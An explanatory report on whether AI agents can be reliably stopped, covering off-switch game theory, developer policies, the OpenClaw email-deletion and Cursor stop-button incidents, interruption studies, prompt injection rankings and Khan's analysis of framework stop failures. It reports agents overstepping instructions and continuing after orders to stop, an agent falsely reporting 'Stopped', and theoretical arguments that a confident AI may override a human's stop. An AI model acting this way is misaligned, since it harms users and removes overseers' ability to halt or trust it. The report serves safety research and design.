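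If asking a human has any downside, an AI that is certain of her preferences never defers to her, even if she makes no mistakes. A company that trains an assistant not to bother its users may therefore weaken the assistant's reason to accept an order to stop.

Designers can't solve this problem by making an AI as unsure as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an AI was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful to the human, and the loss grew with the number of actions it could choose from.

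### Why obey a stop that looks wrong?

All these calculations depend on the AI's own estimates of how good its plan is and how often people make mistakes. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether it is a feature or a bug that such an AI may ignore an order to stop from a fallible human.

In the example, suppose that 10% of the human's answers are wrong and the AI puts the chance of a good outcome at 0.95. It then calculates an expected value of 8.5 for acting and 8.45 for deferring. If its estimate is right, deferring lowers the expected value by only 0.05. But if the true probability is 0.7, deferring is worth 5.7 and acting only 1, so ignoring the human lowers the expected value by 4.7. Deferring is therefore the better choice if there is slightly more than a 1% chance that the estimate is this far off. An AI could in principle allow for this by lowering its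 estimate, but an overconfident AI hasn't done so.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) provides evidence for both sides. It models a person who repeatedly gives a robot orders, some of them unwise, and a robot that infers her preferences from those orders. If the robot's model of her is correct, a robot that makes the best use of the evidence never does worse on average than one that simply obeys, and it does better if she is imperfect. It gains this advantage by sometimes disobeying. As it learns more, it obeys less, until it follows only the orders that are best.

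The results change when the robot's model is wrong. The researchers simulated a robot that lacked some of the features the person cared about, like the robot arm that had no concept of a cat. It disobeyed more than it should have and could do worse than a blindly obedient robot. A robot with irrelevant extra features was more obedient, and the extra features did no harm in the long run. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now designers should err on the side of obedience.

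In Milli and colleagues' proofs, the robot can follow an order only if some set of preferences it can represent would make that order the best choice. In their example, three actions score −1, 0 and 1 on each of the two features the robot knows. Whatever weights the person gives those features, the middle action is never better than both of the others. Milli and colleagues don't apply this to stopping, but stopping is often a middle option, worse than doing the task well and better than doing it badly. A robot with such a model could dismiss every stop order as a mistake, however often the person repeated it.

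Their remedy is a trial period. The robot obeys its first few orders and checks how often its model would have recommended them. If the model would rarely have done so, it is probably missing something, and the robot goes on obeying. In simulations with a trial of ten orders, this robot did better than one without the trial when features were missing from the model, and just as well when none were.

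In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) argues that such checks can fail for the same reason as the rest of the system. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game. In Carey's example, an action is worth either +2 or −50 to the human with equal probability, and the AI doesn't know which. In one case in ten, a programming error reverses a sign, so the AI believes that the possible values are +2 and +54. The AI is still uncertain and still aims to serve the human, but it believes acting is better than stopping in either case, so it can't learn anything from an order to stop that would change its decision.

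In 5% of cases, the fault is present, the true value is −50, and the AI carries on even if ordered to stop. These cases lose 2.5 on average, more than the game can ever gain, so no instructions from the human can make the AI worth using. The 10% fault rate is invented, but a lower rate would only make the loss rarer. The off-switch theorem doesn't help, because it assumes the AI's beliefs are right.

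Hard-coding the AI to stop when told brings the average result back up to a positive 0.9. Even this fails if a faulty AI can avoid the situation in which the button works. Giving the AI a large reward for being shut down makes working systems shut down too. Giving it a reward equal to what it would have received by continuing leaves it indifferent, so a tiny benefit, such as reusing the button's parts, is enough to make it avoid the button.

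Carey argues that people need a stop button most when everything else has gone wrong, so the button shouldn't depend on the system's reward function, prior beliefs and model of the human all being correct. Carey would prefer a small, separately verified module that carries out the stop, in a system with no incentive to disable it.

*Human Control* (2023) proves that an AI of the off-switch kind will shut down when it should if four conditions hold, but these conditions are demanding. One is that the human never requests an unnecessary shutdown, and another is that the AI knows what the human has observed. A single accidental press breaks the first of these, and the theorem then no longer guarantees that the AI will shut down when it should.

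### Taking the stop out of the calculation

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, December 2025) removes the trade-off between stopping and doing the task. It treats shutdown as an "emergency stop" whose value doesn't depend on what the AI is doing. It also requires that the AI never block a stop the human has ordered, or cause one the human hasn't ordered.

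The second requirement rules out an AI that prefers to be stopped. Such an AI could abandon a difficult job, or misbehave until somebody pressed the stop button. A fixed preference for either running or stopping violates one of the two requirements, so the AI's preference has to follow the human's current instruction.

A designer could try to make an AI obey orders to stop by giving it a bonus for complying. Suppose the bonus is 100 and each task is worth 10. The AI will obey a stop that prevents one task, but if blocking the stop lets it finish 11 tasks, it will block the stop, because 110 is more than the bonus. A bigger bonus only raises the number of tasks needed to make blocking worthwhile. An infinite bonus makes the AI useless, because infinity plus 3 equals infinity plus 10, so the AI can't tell a good way of doing a task from a bad one.

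Benavoli and colleagues instead give each option two scores, the first for complying with the stop instruction and the second for the task. The AI compares the compliance scores first and uses the task scores only to break ties. An option scoring (1, 0) therefore beats one scoring (0, 1,000,000), and (1, 10) beats (1, 3). This lets the AI be useful without ever sacrificing compliance for a higher task score.

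This ranking covers what the AI should do once it has an instruction, but it doesn't stop the AI from influencing which instruction it gets, for example by keeping a supervisor uninformed. The researchers acknowledge a related problem, that an AI planning ahead might give something up now to manipulate the button later.

They also assume that human error affects only preferences about the task, since wanting a shutdown is simple enough for an imperfect person to get right. That is plausible for errors of judgement but doesn't cover accidental input, such as an elbow on the keyboard. Suppose the AI thinks there is a probability q that the person meant to order a stop. Stopping then follows her instruction with probability q, and continuing follows it with probability 1 − q. If both kinds of compliance count equally, the AI stops only when q is above 50%, so it would continue despite a 40%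 chance of a real emergency stop.

The designer can change this without giving the task any weight in the decision to stop. If the first score counts a missed override as 1,000 times as bad as a false trigger, the AI stops whenever q, the probability that the override is real, exceeds about 0.1%. Strict priority settles the conflict between stopping and the task, but someone still has to choose the threshold.

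### An accident or a bad decision?

An AI that is ordered to stop can doubt that anyone meant to send the order, or doubt that stopping is wise. The error rate e in the off-switch game covers both unintended and unwise orders. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. The toddler may well press it on purpose, but can't judge the car's driving. In Milli and colleagues' example, a car should yield to an owner who takes over because it is going too fast in snow, but shouldn't let a child switch on manual driving by accident.

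An AI respects what people want when it ignores an accidental press, but it replaces their judgement with its own when it ignores an unwise order. A widely used definition of corrigibility by Soares and colleagues, quoted in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), reflects this difference. Under this definition, a corrigible system "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention". Creators wouldn't normally regard an accidental press as a correction, but they could regard a mistaken order as one.

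| Position | May the AI doubt that the stop was deliberate? | May it doubt that the stop was wise? |
|---|---|---|
| Off-switch game | Yes | Yes |
| Milli and colleagues | Yes | Yes, if its model passes the trial period |
| Carey's hard-coded stop | No | No |
| Strict priority for the stop | The model assumes a clear instruction | No |
| Soares and colleagues' definition | Yes, on a natural reading | No |

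The last position is attractive but hard to put into practice, because the two doubts aren't independent. Suppose people deliberately stop every bad action and no good ones, and accidents stop 1% of the good ones. An AI that gives its action a 0.7 chance of being good should attribute about 2% of stops to accidents. At 0.95 the figure is 16%, and at 0.999 it is 91%, so an AI that is almost sure of its plan will conclude that nearly every stop is an accident. The arithmetic is correct, but it turns the AI's doubts about the human's judgment into doubts about whether the human meant to press the button.

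One way to prevent this is to judge whether a stop was deliberate from the signal alone. The evidence could include how long somebody held the button, whether anyone was near it, or whether the word "stop" came from a film playing in the background. A separate program with no access to the AI's plan could make this judgement, using error rates measured on real people. Ignoring the plan would discard some useful information, since a stop that makes no sense is more likely to be an accident. That loss seems acceptable because the stop would still work when the AI is wrong about its plan.

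Where pausing is safe, the AI can stop first and then ask whether the person meant it. In the example with a 0.7 chance of a good action and a 10% error rate, wrong stops lose an average of 0.7 units per decision, and the AI receives a stop, right or wrong, in 34% of decisions. If asking always revealed the right answer, it would be worthwhile as long as the delay lost no more than about 2 units per stop. The AI should stay stopped until it gets an answer, as a car under the UN lane-keeping rules does after a minimum-risk manoeuvre. It should ask only once, because an AI that keeps arguing its case could wear down a person who was right.

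Stopping some tasks halfway does harm, such as moving a hospital's records between databases. In these cases, the AI should bring the work to a safe point and then stop. The designer should decide in advance what counts as safe, because an AI that decided on the spot could always find one more step to finish.

### What developers tell their models

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. It asks Claude not to undermine "appropriately sanctioned humans" who act as a check on AI, for instance by telling it to stop an action, "even if Claude is confident in its reasoning". The justification resembles Carey's: training is imperfect, so a model may have harmful values or mistaken beliefs, and people need to be able to correct these.

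The document lets Claude object openly to a stop it thinks is unwise, but it may not lie or sabotage anything to prevent one. The phrase "appropriately sanctioned" leaves Claude to judge whether the stop comes from someone entitled to give it. A "stop" that a stranger has hidden in a web page presumably wouldn't qualify.

Askell and Carlsmith rank safety above Claude's other values but call this ranking "holistic rather than strict", so lower priorities still count somewhat in an overall judgement. This is looser than the dictionary ordering in the December 2025 paper. They are firmer about human oversight, which they want Claude to respect even where it seems to conflict with Claude's ethics.

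OpenAI relies more on the ranking of instructions. Its *Model Spec* (2025) calls the assistant "fundamentally a tool" for empowering users and developers, and aims to maximise users' autonomy as far as is safe and feasible. According to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI wants its models to obey a chain of command, which combines the company's published rules with any relevant instructions that it, a developer or a user has given. Models should do so even where not everyone would like the outcome.

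Under such a scheme, a stop presumably binds the model because of who gave it, whether or not the model agrees. But ranking people can create a conflict that an emergency stop button avoids. Suppose a developer has told an agent to finish every backup it starts, and a user tells it to stop in the middle of one. Under ISO's standard, a factory machine's emergency stop overrides every other function, no matter who presses it. A chain of command gives the same result only if it makes an exception for stops, so that a low-ranking person can halt work that a higher-ranking one has ordered.

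## Do today's AI agents stop or change course when told to?

A model that accepts every order to stop will still fail to act on one that arrives too late or that it doesn't recognise as an order. Both can happen with current AI agents because people often stop an agent by sending it a message, as they would with a colleague.

### What happens to a typed "stop"

An AI agent works in a loop. The language model writes a request to use a tool, such as a command that deletes 20 emails. The agent framework, the software around the model, runs the command and adds the result to the conversation. The model then receives the conversation again and writes its next request. The model can't respond to a new message while a tool is running.

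OpenClaw's *Steering queue* documents how one framework handles such messages. OpenClaw runs on the user's own computer and can take instructions through chat apps. By default, a message that arrives during a tool call waits until the call ends. If the model's tool calls run one after another, OpenClaw then skips those it hasn't started. If they run at the same time, they all finish first. OpenClaw then places the message after the tools' results and calls the model again.

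By then, "stop" is one line in a conversation that may also contain the original task, standing instructions from whoever set up the agent, and thousands of lines of tool output. The agent stops only if the model gives that line priority and makes no more tool calls.

The delay matters even if the model is perfectly obedient. Suppose each call deletes 20 emails in five seconds. A "stop" typed just after a call begins comes too late to save those 20 emails, or 200 if the model has asked for ten such calls at once.

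The outcome also depends on a setting that the person typing may not know about.

| OpenClaw's setting | What happens to a message sent during a run |
|---|---|
| Steer (default) | It reaches the model after the current tool calls |
| Followup or collect | It waits until the run is over |
| Interrupt | OpenClaw aborts the run and starts on the new message |

Under "followup" or "collect", an ordinary request to stop reaches the model when there is nothing left to stop.

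Developers are shortening the time users must wait to correct an agent. According to OpenClaw's *v2026.9.2* (2026), users with supported connections can now correct OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before it finishes its response. OpenClaw also has a "Send now" link that interrupts some running tools. If the agent is only waiting for a background command, the link ends the wait but the command keeps running.

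### In-band and out-of-band stops

An in-band stop is a message that the model itself must read and obey. An out-of-band stop works whatever the model does, for example when the framework cancels the run or a person ends the program. OpenClaw's "/stop" command is an out-of-band stop. According to OpenClaw, an authorised stop command takes a separate path and reports the actual outcome, whereas a request in ordinary language "does not confirm that the active turn stopped".

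An in-band stop can include details, such as "stop deleting, and restore anything from my bank". It also lets the agent finish a step that would do harm if left half done. But it fails if the model misreads the message or gives more weight to an earlier instruction. In some tests, models have not complied with a shutdown. An out-of-band stop avoids these problems, but it may leave a file half written.

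OpenClaw also compares incoming messages with a list of stop phrases and cancels the run if one matches. The user can therefore stop the run with any ordinary phrase on the list, without relying on the model to obey it.

### The OpenClaw email incident

On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, posted on X that an OpenClaw agent had deleted emails against her instructions. She had asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". Willison (2026) reproduces her posts and describes her screenshot of the conversation.

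At 6:00 pm Yue asked the agent what it was doing. She typed "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. These in-band stops failed, and the agent kept running commands, including one with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer it was running on and stopped it out of band. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her telling the agent afterwards that it didn't stop "until I killed all the processes on the host".

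Accounts of the damage differ. Goldman's Fortune article *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (2026) reported that the agent had deleted the Meta AI director's entire inbox. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) puts the loss at hundreds of emails.

The cause is less certain than the sequence of events. Yue wrote that the size of her inbox triggered compaction, in which the framework shortens the earlier conversation to make room for more. She believed this removed her instruction to wait. The same setup had worked on a small test inbox for weeks, which fits her explanation.

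Losing that instruction would explain why the agent started deleting, but not why it continued after she told it to stop. Her messages may have waited in a queue while tools ran, or the model may have received them and kept deleting. The screenshot can't show which happened.

Version 2026.2.24 of OpenClaw added "stop openclaw" and the exact phrase "do not do that" to its list of stop phrases (OpenClaw, 2026). These match two of Yue's three messages, so at the time of the incident OpenClaw probably passed both to the model as ordinary text. The release notes don't list her other message, "Stop don't do anything".

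The agent later wrote that it had violated her instruction and promised not to do so again. The apology is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model can write a plausible one without any record of what went wrong. The promise is also text in the conversation, so another compaction could remove it.

### A stop button that didn't stop the agent

A stop button should work out of band, but it can fail too. In *Agent ignoring stop button and calls to stop in the chat*, a user of the code editor Cursor (a version built on 28 December 2025) reported asking its agent to fix a bug, then telling it several times in the chat to stop. When that failed, the user pressed the stop and cancel buttons, but the agent kept restarting things in the terminal, where it runs commands.

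Someone apparently on Cursor's staff replied that the agent had written "Stopped. Waiting for your next instruction." and then immediately started looking for cache files, and called this a critical bug. The problem seemed to disappear after an update, but a later post in the same thread reported it again on a newer version. In *Cursor won't stop sometimes*, a reply to a similar complaint described it as a known issue that the team was working to fix. Until it was fixed, users could close the terminal or restart the editor.

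Two forum threads show why a model's own report that it has stopped is unreliable, though they don't show how often the button fails. A user who reads "Stopped" may look away while the agent is still running commands. The notice should come from the framework, which can check whether any process is still running.

### Correcting an agent in the middle of a task

People also interrupt agents to change the task. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, tested six language models on 165 tasks involving websites such as a shop, a discussion forum and a map. They first ran each task with a request that was incomplete, mistaken or overly detailed. They then replayed the run to 60% of its length and inserted a user message that added a requirement, corrected a mistake or dropped a detail. The agent had to satisfy the revised request.

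The table shows the results for added requirements, calculated from the study's counts.

| Model | Success without the message | Success with the message |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% | 44% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12% | 30% |
| Qwen3 | 8% | 27% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 8% | 22% |

Every model made some use of the new information, usually within about ten actions. The message seldom did harm, since only one to five tasks per model succeeded without it and failed with it. When the message corrected a mistake, Opus again succeeded in just over half the tasks, whereas almost every run without the correction failed.

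These percentages don't show how often the models followed a correction. Some tasks are difficult even when the agent has the full request from the start, so a failure may be unrelated to the interruption. None of the messages told the agent to stop.

One failure shows how an agent can accept a correction without acting on it. The agent was comparing walking and driving times when the user told it to start from a different place. It left the old starting point in the map's form and reported times for the wrong route. In a successful run, the agent changed the form, recalculated the route and answered.

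Zou and colleagues also spread the missing information over up to three messages. Opus's success rate rose from 21% after one message to 42% after three. DeepSeek's fell from 21.2% after the second message to 20.6% after the third, which they interpret as a later update interfering with earlier ones. But the drop is only one task out of 165, so it could easily be chance.

### Interrupting a model while it reasons

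A correction can also arrive while a reasoning model is still writing out the intermediate steps before its answer, which sometimes takes several minutes. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, first released in October 2025, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026) interrupted this process at points between 10% and 90% of its usual length. Their main results cover mathematics and programming problems, using three models that anyone can download: Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral Small 1.2.

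| Interruption | Typical failure | Largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Insert the marker that ends the reasoning | "Leakage": the model continues reasoning inside its answer | Answers up to ten times as long |
| Ask for a faster answer | "Panic": the model abandons its reasoning almost at once | Accuracy drops of up to 30% |
| Correct the problem itself | "Self-doubt": the model questions the correction and keeps to the old problem | Accuracy drops of up to 60% |

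An out-of-band stop would end the program that generates the text. Leakage shows that not every signal from outside the model does this. The researchers closed the reasoning section themselves, but the model kept reasoning in the answer, sometimes in code comments. Their signal changed only the text the model was continuing.

In one case of self-doubt, a user corrected the lowest possible score in a problem from 0 to 1. Because this contradicted the original statement, the model treated the correction as possibly wrong, although its instructions were to expect updates and use them. When corrections came 30% of the way through the reasoning, self-doubt accounted for roughly 80% of the resulting errors.

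Wu and colleagues partly fixed this by adding a few sentences after each correction, in the model's own voice, stating that it had verified that the update came from the user. The added text solved the problem on two easier sets of mathematics questions and reduced it on harder ones. The same words would also make a forged correction more convincing, so a framework should add them only after checking who sent the message.

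The experiment tested fairly small models on single problems, not agents with tools. The researchers couldn't run the same test on the leading companies' models, because those companies don't let outsiders insert text into the models' reasoning.

Both studies relied mainly on models from 2025, and newer models may handle corrections better. Some of the latest research concerns voice agents, which people often interrupt. *Joi-Bench-Task* (2026) tests whether these agents cope when a user withdraws, adds or reprioritises a task while tools are running, some for as long as 60 seconds. *Voice Agents* (2026) describes an evaluation of 27 model configurations in which the system that completed the most tasks was not the one that recovered best from interruptions. It also distinguishes stopping speech from cancelling an action. For example, an assistant told to "stop" while booking a flight could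 stop talking but still make the booking.

### How often people interrupt their agents

Anthropic studied how people supervise its coding agent, Claude Code, in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users interrupted about 5% of the agent's turns and experienced users about 9%. New users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%.

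Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That seems plausible, though experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks or notice mistakes sooner.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) found a similar rate of interruption in an independent dataset of almost 18,000 sessions that open-source programmers voluntarily shared. Users interrupted between 3.5% and 5.2% of Claude Code's turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. If each turn had an independent 4.5% chance of being interrupted, about 60% of 20-turn sessions would include at least one interruption. People therefore use a coding agent's stop control in ordinary work, not just in emergencies.

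Most corrections come after the agent has finished a turn. The median turn lasts about 20 seconds, so people often have little time to interrupt. Baumann and colleagues found that users objected to the agent's work in about 46% of their prompts, while the agent paused to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns. The 46% figure is approximate because a language model classified the objections.

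People often don't read permission requests carefully, which limits how much asking before every action, as Yue had wanted, can reduce the need for interruptions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. In an experiment, 1,053 paid testers each saw one request replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

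Anthropic published these results when it was making the automatic check the default, so it had an interest in the comparison. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, and people may be more careful with files they care about. Still, the decline over a session suggests that frequent requests make people less attentive. Users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, so it may be better to ask them for fewer, larger decisions.

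### When an agent should ignore "stop"

Agents encounter many words that aren't commands from their users. An email may contain "please stop sending these", and a web page may contain a hidden instruction to abandon the task. A voice agent hears people say "mm-hm" to show that they are listening. *IHBench* (2026) notes that earlier tests measure whether voice models can tell such sounds from real interruptions.

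OpenClaw avoids many false triggers by requiring the whole message to match a stop phrase and by treating quoted text as information, not as a command. Like a high override threshold, this strictness can also block real commands. It keeps "Stop by the chemist on the way home" from canceling the run, but it may also ignore "Stop don't do anything". A rule that reacted to every message beginning with "stop" would cancel the run in both cases. For uncertain matches, the framework could hold the next tool call and ask the user.

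Ranking instructions by source lets the same word have a different effect depending on who sent it. The developer's standing instructions, called the system prompt, usually rank first and the user's messages second. Text that a tool brings in, such as an email or a web page, ranks last. Under this ranking, a user's "stop" can end a task that the user requested, but the agent treats "stop" in an email as information rather than a command.

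Models don't always follow the ranking. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) found that they complied with it in 84.6% of conflicts between the system prompt and the user, but in only 69.6% of conflicts between the user and text from a tool. Several models were better at refusing unauthorised actions than at ignoring planted instructions to change the language or facts of an answer. Models might also obey a planted "stop", because it doesn't look dangerous either.

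Some models don't follow the ranking. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) gave eight models conflicting instructions about format, wording and style. Some favoured the system prompt, some the user, and for others the source made no difference. Within the Gemma 4 family, larger models gave the system prompt more weight. Llama-3.1-8B usually followed the user, and the researchers could predict from its internal activity which instruction it would follow. Altering that activity raised the rate at which it followed the system prompt from 13% to 53%, though they tried this on only four conflicts.

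Newer agents resist planted instructions much better. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 attacks, ten times each, on agents available in July 2026. The attacks succeeded 19% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with full access to the computer, and 5.8% with OpenAI's automatic review. Against Anthropic's latest models, they succeeded on average 0.09% of the time without extra safeguards, and never with an automatic check. These attacks tried to cause harm such as fraud or data theft, so the results don't show how the same agents would respond to a planted "stop".

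Instructions are harder to rank when several people share a conversation. By default, OpenClaw lets another approved participant's message join a task that is running. If Bob types "please stop this" during Alice's task, the model can see that the message is from Bob, but it still has to decide whether he may halt her work. A separate stop command can avoid this problem by checking Bob's authorisation before stopping the task.

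An agent that follows the ranking can also miss an override, as in the earlier example of a developer who tells an agent to finish every backup. In that case, a higher score on conflicts between the system prompt and the user would mean that the agent ignores the user more reliably.

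## Can a stop control for AI agents be specified and proved to work?

Typed orders to stop failed in the OpenClaw incident, and Cursor's stop button sometimes failed too. Developers can fix each fault as users report it, but they must define a working stop control before they can show that no faults remain. Laws and guidelines now call for stop controls but mostly don't define them.

### What the rules require

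*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires that people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to override or reverse its output, and to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state.

This duty doesn't apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to postpone them, partly because technical standards were late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, a timeline updated in October 2026, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. An agent that tidies an inbox probably isn't high-risk, so Article 14 may never cover it.

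China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, calls for "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" over highly autonomous operations in version 2.0 of its AI Safety and Governance Framework. AI safety experts who met in Singapore in May 2026 listed interruptibility among ten principles for managing agents. Interruptibility means that people can safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and that the agent can't tamper with the controls. The experts want developers to build these controls outside the agent's reasoning.

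None of this defines what must stop. An agent may have handed part of its work to other agents, shared its access keys with them and started tasks in parallel. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* criticises a risk profile from UC Berkeley for treating shutdown as the end of a single entity, because "killing the parent does not recall the children".

The rules also set no time limit. An agent that sends four emails a second and takes ten seconds to wind down sends 40 more after someone presses the button, and could still count as having halted in a safe state. The rules also don't cover how to handle accidental stops, such as whether the agent may resume and who has to confirm it. The emergency-stop standard for factory machines covers this with a latch, a manual reset and a separate start command. European standards for AI may fill these gaps, but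 by October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one for high-risk systems, on quality management.

### Turning "stop" into something to check

Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, starts from the moment an action takes effect outside the agent and the tool can no longer take it back, such as when it hands an email over for delivery. What the agent computes before that moment doesn't count. This makes it possible to state a stop as conditions that each run either meets or breaks:

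- No outside effect occurs after the user is told that the agent has stopped.
- Every action already under way has a defined fate: it finishes before that moment, never takes effect, or is reported as uncertain.
- Each intended action takes effect at most once, even if someone pauses and resumes the agent.
- The display shows "stopped" only when that is true.

The first and third match two of the four conditions in Khan's study. The other two are that an action that needs approval must not take effect while the person is deciding, and must never take effect if they reject it.

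These conditions still allow a slow stop. If the user presses the button at time t₀ and sees "stopped" at time t₁, the first condition covers only what happens after t₁. A framework that took an hour to respond would pass. The designer therefore needs a limit as well:

t₁ − t₀ ≤ D

D might be two seconds for an agent that sends emails and longer for one that must finish a database transfer safely.

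It is hard to define what happens to actions under way when the work is spread over several systems. *Airlock* (2026) compares the stop functions in existing software. In A2A, a protocol through which agents give each other tasks, an agent that receives a cancellation tries to carry it out but may fail. In MCP, which connects models to tools, the receiver of a cancellation "is not obligated to actually stop the work". Microsoft's Semantic Kernel lets agents finish the message they are working on. A framework built on any of these can guarantee only that it has requested a stop.

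The model needs accurate information too. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), which examines the software around a model, found that when a stop closed an open request for approval, the framework sent the model the message "denied, do not retry". The user hadn't rejected that action and might want it later. This is mode confusion on the machine's side, because the model now has incorrect information about what the user decided.

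*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* recommends testing the stop button in every phase of a run, including while a tool is working, while an approval request is open and while the framework waits to retry. It suggests running some of these tests thirty times, because faults that depend on timing don't appear in every run. One of the paper's own stop tests failed once in ten grouped runs, and nobody found out why.

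Even thirty repetitions can miss a fault. If a fault occurs in 10% of runs, there is a 4% chance that all thirty will pass (0.9³⁰). If it occurs in 1% of runs, the chance is 74%. In a framework with a million users, that fault would occur constantly, which is a reason to look for proofs as well as tests.

### Six frameworks that don't fully stop

Khan tested the pause, cancel and timeout functions of six open-source agent frameworks with small programs that recorded when each action took effect. The tests used no language model, so any failure came from the framework.

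| Framework | Another action takes effect during an approval pause | Action repeats on resuming | Action takes effect after cancellation | Action takes effect after a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes | No |
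| CrewAI | Has no approval step before actions | Not tested | Yes | Takes effect after the deadline, before the timeout is reported |

Every framework broke at least one of the conditions, though the developers hadn't formally promised to meet them. Khan argues that names such as "cancel" and the frameworks' documentation lead users to expect that the conditions will be met, and leaves it to the developers to say which gaps are bugs and which are deliberate.

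The failures are ordinary concurrency faults, which arise when parts of a program run at the same time. Suppose an agent decides in one step to issue a refund, which needs a person's approval, and to email the customer that the money is coming. The framework starts both actions in parallel, so the email goes out while the refund waits. If the person then rejects the refund, the customer has already been told to expect it.

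The speed of the person's answer makes no difference. In 1,000 randomly generated LangGraph workflows, all 577 actions that shared a step with the approval request took effect during the pause. None of the 331 parallel actions due in later steps did, nor did any of the 363 that depended on the approval.

Cancellation, by contrast, fails because a Python program can cancel code that regularly hands control back to the framework but can't force a worker thread, a part of the program running alongside the rest, to stop. When the user cancels, the framework stops waiting for the thread and reports that the run is over, but the thread keeps running and sends its email. Timeouts fail the same way, except that a clock triggers the cancellation. The OpenAI Agents SDK avoids the problem for some tools by not allowing timeouts on tools it can't interrupt.

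LangGraph repeats actions because of how it saves progress. When a run resumes, the framework restarts the interrupted step from the beginning, so an email the step sent before the pause goes out again. Three other frameworks save the finished work and don't repeat it.

It is less clear how often this matters in practice. Khan also ran four language models on three tasks chosen because they tend to make models request several tools at once. In 215 of 1,200 runs, an action took effect during the approval pause. The rate was 44% for GPT-4o, 19% for Llama 3.3, 9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and zero for a DeepSeek model. The test program always placed the risky action alongside the approval request rather than after it, so the failure was almost certain once a model requested several tools together.

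On an independent customer-service benchmark, GPT-4o and Claude usually made one change at a time. They produced 71 batches of requests that included a consequential action. None of these also included a harmless lookup, but nine of GPT-4o's 52 contained two or more consequential actions. Newer models may behave differently. Khan also found 13 public reports of stop functions failing, but none in which a user noticed an action taking effect during an approval pause. Users may not notice because they have no reason to check whether something they rejected happened anyway.

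### A gate outside the agent

Khan argues that a framework that runs actions in parallel has only three options during an approval pause. It can hold back all the other actions in the step, let some of them take effect too early, or check each one at a point that the step's own schedule doesn't control. SoundGate, a small separate program that Khan wrote, takes the last option. Before a tool does anything with outside consequences, it submits the action to the gate, which goes through these checks in order:

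1. If someone has cancelled the run, refuse.
2. If the gate has already released this action, refuse it as a duplicate.
3. If a person has rejected this action, refuse.
4. If the action needs approval, hold it until a person decides.
5. Otherwise, release it.

The tool acts only if the gate releases the action. A thread that survives a cancellation can keep computing, but the gate blocks its email at the first check. The second check blocks repeated steps. The framework still has all its concurrency faults, but they no longer have effects outside it.

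The gate holds individual actions rather than whole runs, so in the refund example, the email would still go out during the pause unless the developer had marked it as needing approval too.

Developers must also name actions consistently. The name "refund for order 1042" stays the same when a step repeats, so the gate detects the duplicate. If the framework generated a random name for each attempt, the gate would treat the second refund as a new action.

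The rule against duplicates can also cause an action to be lost. If a tool crashes after the gate releases an email but before the tool sends it, the gate refuses the next attempt and the email is never sent. A lost action is usually better than a duplicate, such as paying somebody twice, but someone has to notice the missing email and send it under a new name.

Khan's proofs cover the gate's rules: it never releases an action twice, never releases a rejected action or one from a cancelled run, and holds any action that needs approval. A model checker explored every order of events for up to four runs with three actions each and found no violation in 74,805,201 states. A separate proof by induction extends the result to any number of runs and actions.

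These proofs cover a mathematical model of the gate, and the running program could differ from it. Khan ran the same 12 million random operations through both and found no differences. Another tool checked the program's code in small cases where two requests arrive at the same time.

The work uncovered faults in the gate. In an early version, a tool could submit an action that needed approval, then submit it again marked as not needing any. The gate released the action but kept the first request open, so a later approval released it a second time. Randomised tests found this fault after ordinary tests had missed it. The model checker then found that a late rejection could leave the gate's records listing an action as both released and rejected.

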